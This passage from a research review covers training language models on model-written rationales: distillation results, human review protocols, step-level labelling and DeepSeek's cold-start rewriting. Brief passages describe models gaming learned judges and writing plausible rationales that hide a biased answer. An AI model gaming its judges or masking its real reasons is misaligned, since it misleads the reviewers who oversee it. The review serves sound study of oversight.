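| Countdown | Llama | – | 38% | 21% |
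| Countdown | Qwen | – | 34% | 18% |

Gemma and Llama scored higher after training on model-written solutions than on human ones in every test with results for both, even when all the model's answers were wrong. Llama also reached 23% on MATH500 after training on its own solutions with correct final answers. Qwen gained nothing on MATH500 or GSM8K, where it could already solve 53% and 69% of the problems, respectively, before training. Chandra and colleagues suspect it had little left to learn from such problems.

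On MATH500, Gemma and Llama scored no better after training on thousands of human solutions than they did with no training and four worked examples in the input. Gemma scored 17% and Llama 19% in both cases.

These scores are the highest each student reached at any point in training, so they overstate every student's performance. The Gemma result on MATH500 is well supported. Over five repeated runs, Gemma averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer solutions and 22.3% with right-answer ones. The Llama result is weaker. Llama's average over the whole of training was 17% with human solutions, 18% with the teacher's right-answer solutions and only 15% with the wrong-answer ones.

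### Why wrong answers can still teach

Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. One is that a solution with a wrong answer can contain mostly good steps. They read ten of the Gemma teacher's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning.

One problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The choice must include English and at least one mathematics course, so the answer is 9. In one solution, the teacher found the 3 programmes with both mathematics courses, then counted the same 3 twice more and reached 9 by luck. In another, it correctly split the problem into both mathematics courses, Algebra only and Geometry only, but miscounted the last two cases and got 15. A filter that checks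 only the final answer keeps the first solution and discards the second, even though the second uses a better method.

Singh and colleagues suspected the other explanation, that a student learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, but 0.57 on the teacher's solutions with right answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers.

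To test this, Chandra and colleagues had the Gemma teacher rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own words but keep the same logical steps. Trained on these rewrites, Gemma-2-2B reached 20%, halfway between its scores with the original human solutions and with the teacher's own. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the teacher's solutions that reached the right answer. Rewriting also helped all three students on MBPP. So the steps people had chosen were good training material, and at least part of the disadvantage came from how people had worded them.

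It is less clear that closeness made the rewriting work. The rewriting reduced the text's perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, only from 3.996 to 3.873. That lowers the log loss by about 0.03, much less than the 0.29 gap in starting loss between human and teacher solutions, though the two measurements may not be strictly comparable. In the published example, the rewritten solution also ends with a "Final Answer" line in the format specified in the test prompt, which the human original lacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting, or from spelling out the steps more fully.

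Rationales can be easy for the student to predict and still be poor training data. Chandra and colleagues asked the teacher for solutions full of invented formulas and mixed them with its right-answer solutions. The absurd solutions were as easy for the student to predict as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. But Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 23% with no absurd solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the training set. When they made up all of it, accuracy was 8%, below the 12% the model scored before training. The Countdown results support the same conclusion, since right-answer solutions worked far better than wrong-answer ones from the same teacher.

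### Worked solutions are not monologues

*Shape of Thought* compares a model's solutions with worked solutions written by people, not with the human monologues that MIRI wanted to buy. The comparison is evidence that student models can learn more from a model's solutions than from people's finished ones. Monologues might be easier to learn from, because they show more of the steps, or harder, because people's thoughts are so irregular.

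*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. Twenty long rationales from a reasoning model were enough to get a base model to reason at length. Carefully designed human-written solutions did not have this effect, even after several rounds of refinement. Text from an ordinary model also failed, even though another model had edited it to add checking and reflection. This is real evidence against the expectation that human text would work better. But the human texts were again solutions designed for the purpose, and the experiment measured whether the base model began to reason at length, not whether its reasoning was trustworthy.

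### Better answers with worse steps

Accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of a student's rationales. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) points out that reasoning models write rambling text, which makes it hard to judge whether their steps are valid. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took on this task for medical questions, where the answer is a single option letter but the reasoning behind it is a long chain of claims about symptoms, tests and alternative diagnoses.

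One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2 for questions from US medical licensing exams. It then split Qwen's rationales on 1,273 test questions into steps and gave Kimi-K2.6 each step with the question and the correct answer. Kimi labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. The accuracy figures below come from a majority vote over 64 answers per question, and the error rates leave out uncertain steps.

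| Qwen3-8B | Questions right | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| After distillation from Qwen3-14B | 78.8% | 41.1% |
| After distillation from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | 50.3% |

DeepSeek's own rationales had an error rate of only 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Results for other students fit this account. The error rate rose by 6 points for a 14-billion-parameter student and 8 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, much less than the 20 points for Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy and a 56.5% error rate, improved on both measures, apparently because it had so much to learn that the teacher's rationales supplied knowledge as well as style. Jiang and colleagues did not identify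 the full cause.

The accuracy gain needed little new medical knowledge. Distillation corrected the student's majority vote on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option had already been its second most common answer. A small shift in the votes was enough to change the result. Each step of a rationale, however, contains a claim that can be wrong on its own.

One model's judgement of another may be unreliable. Other judges gave different error rates, but every version of the test showed an increase of about 8 to 20 points. The increase also persisted when the judge did not see the correct answer, and when Jiang and colleagues rewrote the rationales to swap their tones. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the distilled student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. With only about 50 steps per model,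 the expert's check is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the judges' results. It is therefore much more certain that errors increased than what the exact rates are.

An outcome filter would not have solved the problem, because the error rate in the student's reasoning rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions it got right both before and after distillation. Readers would get no warning from the wording either, since the distilled student used cautious language about as often as before. The errors were concentrated in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, where a doctor would most need to trust the text. The error rate in those steps doubled from 31% to 62%.

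To test whether the distilled student had begun to produce its answer first and its reasons afterwards, Jiang and colleagues asked for an answer partway through the rationale. The student's answer was less settled before it began writing than the original model's, and it became settled later. Its answers may depend on its rationales at least as much as before, even though more of the claims in them are false. A rationale's causal effect on the answer therefore has to be checked separately from its factual accuracy.

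This pattern does not hold on every dataset. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short rationales, accuracy rose slightly but the error rate did not increase. On GSM8K, the student's share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3% after distillation, but the teacher's steps were also worse than the original student's.

### Whether the student can use a correct rationale

The medical results suggest that a teacher's rationale can be correct and still be poor training data for a particular student. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this before training. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a rationale whose answer is known to be correct, and have it write four continuations from each point. The rationale's prefix recovery is the share of these 12 continuations that reach the correct answer.

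The experiment used the same 1,000 rationales with three sizes of Qwen3 student model. Half were "fragile", chosen because the smallest student had a low success rate on them, and half were "robust".

| Student size | All rationales | Robust half | Fragile half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored in between, at 85.5% overall. Because of how Li and colleagues chose the rationales, the averages don't show what a developer should expect from an ordinary dataset. The study does show that the same correct text can be easy for one student to continue and hard for another. For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile rationales was 66 points when it saw a quarter of the text and 23 points when it saw three quarters. It evidently couldn't do some of the early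 steps in the fragile rationales, but it could often finish once the teacher had done them.

Prefix recovery is also an incomplete measure of reasoning, because a student that ignores the teacher's text and solves the problem independently gets full marks. Developers should therefore also test the student with none of the rationale and measure how much each added portion helps.

Where a small student struggles, Li and colleagues recommend training it on more than the teacher's words. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the one token the teacher wrote at each point. Their alternative compares the student's probabilities *p* with the teacher's probabilities *q* for every possible next token *v*, and minimises the reverse KL divergence:

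D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) · log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

This method penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability, but lets it choose among several good ones. Accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 4.3 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion one. It did not change for the 4-billion student and fell by a point for the 8-billion one. The two larger students also used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The method needs the teacher's full set of token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide.

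### Choosing between the student's own text and a teacher's

The main advantage of a teacher is that it solves more of the training problems. In *Shape of Thought*, Gemma-2-2B had only 1,295 of its own MATH solutions with right answers to train on. It scored 19% after training on them, compared with 23% after training on the teacher's 5,809. Llama-3.1-8B had 3,497 solutions of its own and scored about the same with them as with the teacher's larger set, 23% against 22%. A student that already solves a fair share of the problems may not need a teacher.

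Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, argue more strongly for a model's own text. They trained a reasoning model to write shorter rationales, using about 1,000 examples either from the model itself or from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 50.0% and 53.3% on two sets of competition problems when trained on its own text, compared with 43.3% and 26.7% when trained on DeepSeek's. Each set has only 30 problems, so the first difference amounts to two problems. Before this training, the model had scored 73.3% on the first set, so the comparison is partly about which text lowers accuracy less. Training on another set of 1,000 external rationales gave 46.6% and 50.0%, nearly as good as the model's own text. The evidence for preferring a student's own text is suggestive at best, though it fits what Singh and colleagues found with PaLM 2.

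If accuracy is the only goal, a sensible approach is to use the student's own correct solutions where it can produce enough of them, and a teacher's where it can't. A reasonable first choice of teacher is a model from the same family that isn't too much stronger than the student. The developer can compare a few candidates with little compute by measuring how much their rationales help the student finish the problem.

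If people will read the rationales, the choice between the student's own text and a teacher's depends more on what the student knows. The student's own text can contain bad reasoning, but training on it doesn't teach the student to imitate the claims of a better-informed model. Training on a teacher's text does, and the medical results show how badly this can turn out when checking the answer tests only a small part of what the rationale claims. The risk is lower in arithmetic, where a false step usually makes the answer wrong. A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its text, so the developer should record which model wrote each rationale. With either source, the developer should check the steps the student writes after training, because Qwen3-8B got half of its medical steps wrong despite a clean training set and better answers.

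## Having people review model rationales instead of writing them

An outcome filter doesn't check the steps in a rationale, so one remedy is to have people read the steps. Judging a rationale takes less time than writing one, so the same budget covers much more text. Reviewers can accept or reject a whole rationale, rank several rationales for the same question, or label each step.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole rationale

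Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge rationales instead of writing them. They used two sets of questions. One was CommonsenseQA. The other was SNLI, which gives two sentences and asks whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. Their method has four steps:

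1. A program gives GPT-3 between 8 and 24 worked examples, followed by a new question and its correct answer. GPT-3 writes a short rationale for that answer.
2. GPT-3 writes five candidates per question, one by always taking the most probable token and four by sampling.
3. Three crowdworkers separately judge whether each candidate is acceptable.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model, T0-3B, to predict these judgements. On new questions, this filter scores the five candidates and picks the best.

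The researchers gave GPT-3 the answer before it wrote a rationale, as STaR does on the model's second attempt. They did this because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge a rationale fairly when they disagreed with its answer. The crowdworkers therefore judged GPT-3's reasons for an answer it was given, not the reasoning it would have used to reach one.

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare GPT-3's rationales with human-written ones on 250 questions from each of three collections. Two of them, CoS-E and ECQA, contain rationales for CommonsenseQA, and the third, e-SNLI, contains rationales for SNLI. Each cell in the table gives the share of votes for GPT-3's rationales, then the share for the human-written ones. The remaining votes were ties.

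| Human collection | GPT-3 with crowd-written examples | GPT-3 with the researchers' examples | The researchers' examples and the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% to 20.3% | 78.9% to 7.2% | 93.5% to 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% to 52.7% | 45.7% to 44.5% | 70.1% to 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% to 63.6% | 40.7% to 49.6% | 43.2% to 49.9% |

The result depends heavily on the human text. CoS-E contains many ungrammatical rationales, and other researchers wrote ECQA to fix its problems. ECQA may also have been at a disadvantage, because its rationales explain why the other options are wrong and the crowdworkers couldn't see those options. On e-SNLI, the crowdworkers still narrowly preferred the human text after filtering. GPT-3 also needed some good human writing to do well. Its results improved on all three collections when the researchers replaced the crowd-written examples with 115 they had written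 carefully themselves.

To test the filter, Wiegreffe and colleagues counted how often it picked a rationale that all three crowdworkers had accepted.

| Method of picking one candidate in five | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| The one GPT-3 gave the highest probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| A filter that sees only the rationale | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| The full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
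| A perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by about 7 or 8 points but performed well below a perfect filter. No filter could have succeeded on nearly half of the SNLI questions, because none of the five candidates satisfied all three crowdworkers.

A filter given neither the question nor the answer achieved more than half of the full filter's gain over random choice. Much of what made a rationale acceptable could therefore be detected from its text alone, without checking whether it supported the answer. In a separate set of ratings, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar but only 0.05 with whether the rationale added new information. Even so, when the full filter chose a candidate other than GPT-3's most probable one, its choice more often added information and supported the answer, though the grammar was slightly worse.

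Crowdworkers earned 20 cents for judging five candidates, which took them 35 to 39 seconds, so the training and validation judgements for each question set cost only about $600 in pay. A filter trained on one judgement per candidate did almost as well as one trained on three. But workers spent only about seven seconds on each rationale, and these rationales were just a sentence or two long, while a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

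### Ranking several rationales

Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR's rationales with human ones. They took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each question had three rationales: one from the model before training, one from the model after training, and a human one from CoS-E. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the rationales for ten of these questions by how well they justified the answer.

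The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one than the reverse, which works out to preferring it about 64% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order and ended every rationale with the same sentence, partly to hide which ones a person had written. This didn't fully hide the source, since nearly all of the model's rationales begin with "The answer must be" and the human ones don't.

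Zelikman and colleagues took the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, and did not conclude that the model wrote them as well as people can. Their human examples support this. One question asks in what geological feature a person will find fungus growing, and the human rationale for "cave" is "Rivers flow trough valleys." This sentence appears word for word more than 400 times in a later version of CoS-E. The large win in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues was also against CoS-E. The two results show that a model can write better rationales than careless crowd workers, but they are poor evidence about how it compares with careful human writers. Neither study included monologues of the kind MIRI wanted.

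Ranking also can't show whether any rationale is good enough. One question is about ships in a storm when the sun comes out, and its official answer is "bottom out". The three rationales are that ships in a storm are in the middle of the ocean, that the sun is a source of energy, and that the storm is over. None of them supports the answer, but a crowdworker still had to rank one first.

The same problem remains when a developer turns rankings into scores. The usual method gives each rationale a score *s* and fits the scores to the choices people made:

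P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. This means the scores have no natural point below which a rationale is unacceptable. A developer who uses rankings to choose training data therefore also needs to ask reviewers whether the top-ranked rationale is acceptable.

### Labelling each step

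A single verdict on a long rationale doesn't show where it went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps in solutions to MATH problems written by a model based on GPT-4. The model wrote one step on each line.

The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative, so even a correct step is negative if it is unreasonable or too hard to check. The labellers saw the final answer but no model solution, so that they wouldn't favour a particular method. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

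The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions end in a wrong answer. The researchers chose wrong solutions that their best current scoring model rated highly, because each must contain at least one mistake that the model missed. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

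They then trained a process reward model, which reads a solution and estimates the probability *p* that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying together each step's probability of being correct. Twenty steps at 99% give a score of 82%, but a single step at 10% keeps the score below 10% however good the others are. When the model chose from many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

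Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it "encourages models to follow a process endorsed by humans". This is plausible, but they did not test it. They measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer, not whether readers understood the solutions better. They also left training the solution-writing model on the step labels to later work, so the labels affected which solutions they picked but not how the model reasoned.

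In Uesato and colleagues' earlier experiment, feedback on steps reduced the number of correct answers with wrong steps, which supports the claim that step labels can make the reasoning more correct. But people can approve a step without knowing whether the model used it to reach its answer.

Developers have since looked for ways to replace the human labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes expert labelling of every step as too expensive at scale. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several replacements, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue a solution from a given step several times and labels the step by how often the continuations are correct. This is much cheaper, but it removes the human endorsement that the interpretability argument depends on. A strange or irrelevant step gets a good label if the model can still reach the right answer after it.

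Another option is to have a stronger model label the steps, with people checking a sample. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents and answer questions from them, the research team checked 50 of these sequences and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. The study also compared the labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

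Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for steps of written reasoning. *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a reasoning step adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison, so the figure is imprecise, but agreement was still lowest on the kind of text most relevant to reviewing rationales.

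Training a model on a learned judge's scores adds a further risk. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such judges are opaque and can be gamed, so a model may learn steps that score well but aren't good. Human reviewers can be gamed too, especially if they spend only a few seconds on each rationale.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

A reviewer who follows every step of a rationale may feel that they know how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested part of this belief by checking whether readers could identify which earlier step influenced a later one.

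They first measured the influence directly. Let *q* be the question and *s*₁, *s*₂, … the sentences of the model's reasoning. To find out whether sentence *c* influences a later sentence *t*, they deleted sentence *c*, kept everything else before *t*, and had the model write sentence *t* again. Sentence *c* counts as an influence if the new sentence differs in meaning:

M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*_c)

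Here M is the next sentence that the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always took the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted pairs rated 2 or less as different and pairs rated 8 or more as the same, and dropped the rest. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

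The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved 15 GSM8K problems. The problems were easy, so readers could concentrate on the reasoning. Each test question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Readers had to pick the only one whose removal would change the target, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. As a hint, they also saw the opening words of what the model wrote when the correct sentence was missing.

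Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 questions each and got 29.0% right on average. The best reader scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or technology, familiarity with AI reasoning, and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

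The average combines 37.8% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing. Readers must often have picked a sentence that looked important but whose removal made no difference.

Two of the published examples show how this happens. In one, the target sentence is that each of James's sprints is 60 metres. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres. In the other, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see," though most readers thought it depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. Without those opening words, the model went straight on to state the total.

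These examples also show the limits of the test. The 60 metres also appear in the question, so deleting the sentence that repeats them removes no information. When two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may have no effect, even if the model uses that fact. And when two next sentences are almost equally probable, a small change to the earlier text can change which one the model writes. The model might then take the same steps in a different order and reach the same answer. The test did not measure the effect on the final answer.

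Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language in a way that is foreign to people, but the study also had no human-written text for comparison. Readers might do just as badly at guessing which sentence of a person's monologue led to the next. The study covers only two models and simple arithmetic. It does show that a careful reader of this kind of text can't reliably tell what the model would have written if one sentence had been missing, so a reviewer's approval is very weak evidence of causal dependence.

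### Faults that reviewers can and cannot see

Reviewers can catch a fault only if it leaves some trace in the text they read.

| Fault | Visible in the text? | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A false step | Yes | Knowledge of the subject, and time |
| A missing, circular or irrelevant reason | Yes | The question and its answer |
| Garbled text or private shorthand | Yes | An ordinary reader |
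| An answer the model settled on before it wrote the reasons | Usually not | Tests on the model |
| A hint or bias that the rationale leaves out | No | A record of the input, and tests that vary it |
| A step that has no effect on the answer | No | Removing or editing the step |

Even the visible faults can be hard to find. A crowdworker with only seven seconds would surely have missed most of the errors that a clinical expert found in Qwen3-8B's medical steps. Whether a step leaves a gap is also partly a matter of judgement, since one that is obvious to a mathematician may need three more lines of explanation for someone else.

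Crowdworkers' judgements of GPT-3's rationales show how hard hidden faults can be to detect. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the questions itself, it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. They then compared its rationales for the questions it got right with those for the questions it got wrong. GPT-3 had written every rationale to support the correct answer, so its rationales for the questions it got wrong defended answers it would not have given.

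Crowdworkers found GPT-3's rationales about equally acceptable whether or not GPT-3 would have given the correct answer itself. On a scale from −1 to 1, CommonsenseQA rationales averaged 0.5 in both cases. On SNLI, the average was −0.1 when GPT-3 would have been correct and 0.1 when it wouldn't. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against using these rationales in real applications until researchers understand this better.

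Bias is a more worrying case. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could pick an answer immediately, for biased reasons, and then write an unbiased rationale for it. For example, a model that screens job applications might reject someone because of their name and then cite a gap in their employment. If the gap is real, every sentence in the rationale is true and relevant. A reviewer couldn't detect the bias by reading the rationale, but might detect it by changing the name and running the model again.

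A short calculation shows why more review doesn't help with faults like this. Let *u* be the share of rationales with a given fault, *d* the share of these that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of the other rationales that they reject. After review, the share with the fault is

*u*(1 − *d*) / [*u*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)]

In the earlier example with five options, 23% of the rationales that passed the outcome filter were unsound. If reviewers reject 70% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, the unsound share falls to about 9%. But if a fault can't be detected from the text, reviewers reject rationales with and without it at the same rate, so *d* equals *f* and the unsound share stays at *u*, even if they reject 90% of the rationales.

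A pass also covers only the text that the reviewer read, not what the model writes after training.

### A practical review protocol

Reviewers can still help a lot with visible faults, provided the developer measures their performance. One way to measure it is to mix human-written and model-written rationales without telling reviewers which is which. Reviewers who knew might judge the model's text more harshly or trust it too much. The developer should remove names, standardise the formatting and shuffle the order. Giving every rationale the same closing sentence, as in the STaR comparison, isn't enough if the opening words reveal the source. A simple check is to ask reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each rationale. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed. The human rationales must also be good, since outperforming those in CoS-E is weak evidence that the model's are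 good.

To measure how many faults reviewers catch, the developer can insert a known error into some sound rationales, such as a wrong number, a missing step or an irrelevant reason. The developer also includes unaltered sound rationales in the same batch to measure how often reviewers reject good text. These two rates estimate *d* and *f* in the formula above. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The planted errors should be about as subtle as the model's own, because if they are easier to spot, the estimate of *d* will be too high.

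Lightman and colleagues did something similar with real solutions in which they had already marked the bad steps. Before most of the labelling began, each labeller had to judge 30 of these solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Each later round included another 10 to 20. The researchers removed labellers whose work had become too inaccurate and used the results to teach the rest about common mistakes.

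At least two people should review each rationale in a sample without seeing each other's verdicts. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who each accept 90% of the rationales at random will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 84% would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.11. If kappa is low, the instructions may be vague or the question may have no clear answer. A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are accurate. In the study by Levy and colleagues, half of the questions produced a popular answer, and most of those answers were wrong. Agreement should therefore be read alongside the results on planted errors.

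Requiring several reviewers to approve each rationale keeps out more faulty rationales but also rejects more sound ones. Suppose each reviewer approves 30% of the faulty rationales and rejects 10% of the sound ones. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, 2.7% of the faulty rationales and 73% of the sound ones would get past all three. In practice, the same fluent mistake will fool several people, so more than 2.7% of the faulty rationales will get through.

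Reviewers should record the first bad step and a reason for every rejection. A short list of reasons is easier to count than free comments. The published rationales from the STaR experiments suggest some categories:

| Reason for rejection | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives no reason | Asked where else people can gain knowledge, the model repeats the question and answers "meeting". |
| Circular | A singer catches his foot on a wire. The model writes that the answer must be something that would make him stumble, so he would stumble. |
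| Irrelevant | The sun is a source of energy, so the ships "bottom out". |
| Assumes an unknown fact | Asked what might happen to a bottle that someone hits, the model writes that the bottle is broken. |
| Contradicts its own answer | The model argues for a filtering straw, then picks the letter for water. |

The list also needs options for false steps, missing steps and unreadable text, and one that lets reviewers say they don't know enough to judge. Without that last option, reviewers may approve rationales just because they sound expert.

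Reading MIRI's planned 30 million words would take one person a year, so few developers will have people read every rationale. They can instead train a filter on a reviewed sample, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, and then have people check a random sample of the rationales it accepts. If reviewers find no faults in a sample of 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted rationales contain a fault these reviewers would notice. If the reviewers catch only 70% of planted errors, the limit for faults of that kind rises to about 1.4%.

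The developer should keep the rejected rationales, and the reasons for rejecting them, with the dataset's provenance records. These reasons also show what to fix. Many false steps suggest that the model needs better knowledge or that the questions are too hard for it. If most of the rejected rationales are correct but hard to follow, the developer may be able to rewrite them instead of throwing them away.

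## Rewriting model reasoning in a human style

A rationale can reach the right answer by sound steps and still be very hard to read. Rewriting should make it readable without losing the reasoning. The best-documented attempt was for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A long supplement to the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company turned raw model reasoning into conversational text.

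### How DeepSeek made its cold-start data

The raw reasoning came from an earlier model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It rewarded only right answers and a required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

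DeepSeek wanted R1 to write readably before its own reinforcement learning began, so it prepared a few thousand examples, which it calls cold-start data:

1. R1-Zero writes several rationales for each question, with a sampling setting that produces varied text.
2. A program keeps the rationales that have a right answer and a readable format. Its rules reject repetitive text and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrite some of the rationales in a more natural, conversational style.
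4. A language model sees these rewrites as examples and rewrites more rationales in the same style. This was apparently DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base.
5. People check the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek-V3 also translated the reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a short solution to follow it, because R1-Zero ended with a bare answer. The prompt for these solutions required V3 to stay faithful to the reasoning and add no new steps. For the rewritten reasoning, the supplement quotes only the instruction to translate. It also doesn't specify whether the people in step 5 compared each rewrite with the original. Without that comparison, they could spot a false step but not one that the rewrite had left out.

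For sums as easy as 1 + 2, DeepSeek used V3 instead of R1-Zero, showing it some sample responses and having it write a few lines of first-person thought that began with words like "I need to". The cold-start data therefore combined R1-Zero's steps, the annotators' edits, V3's wording and some reasoning that V3 made up to fit the format.

### Why DeepSeek wanted a human style

DeepSeek describes its motivation as "primarily product-driven", because users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek preferred reasoning that first works out what the problem asks, then goes through the details, reflecting and checking along the way.

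In the supplement, DeepSeek warns that these patterns may produce "unwarranted trust", and that the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. It also suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow. DeepSeek never claimed that the rewriting made the reasoning more faithful.

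Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), writing from outside DeepSeek, give a similar warning in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They point out that R1's human-like patterns may result in large part from how DeepSeek selected and corrected its training data, so the patterns are weak evidence that the model rediscovered human ways of reasoning.

Some of the human tone was present before the rewriting. During training, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and its use of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. V3-Base's training data had already included a vast amount of human writing, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning probably made some of these habits more common, and the rewriting then made the style more personal and consistent.

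R1's checks often look more thoughtful than they are, and a phrase like "let me make sure" doesn't necessarily mean the model was uncertain. Marjanović and colleagues describe a problem in which a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. R1 gets the correct total of 3, then repeatedly questions the meaning of "half that much" and reaches the same conclusion each time. On a harder problem about seating people around a table, R1 reached the right answer, 720, early on, but later got 240 and 480 by other approaches. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 isn't faithfully monitoring its own progress when it constantly re-examines what it has just confidently checked.

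### Scores at each stage

DeepSeek reports scores for three intermediate models, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, on benchmarks including CNMO 2024 (a Chinese mathematics olympiad), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base with reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
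| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 with reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 with more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

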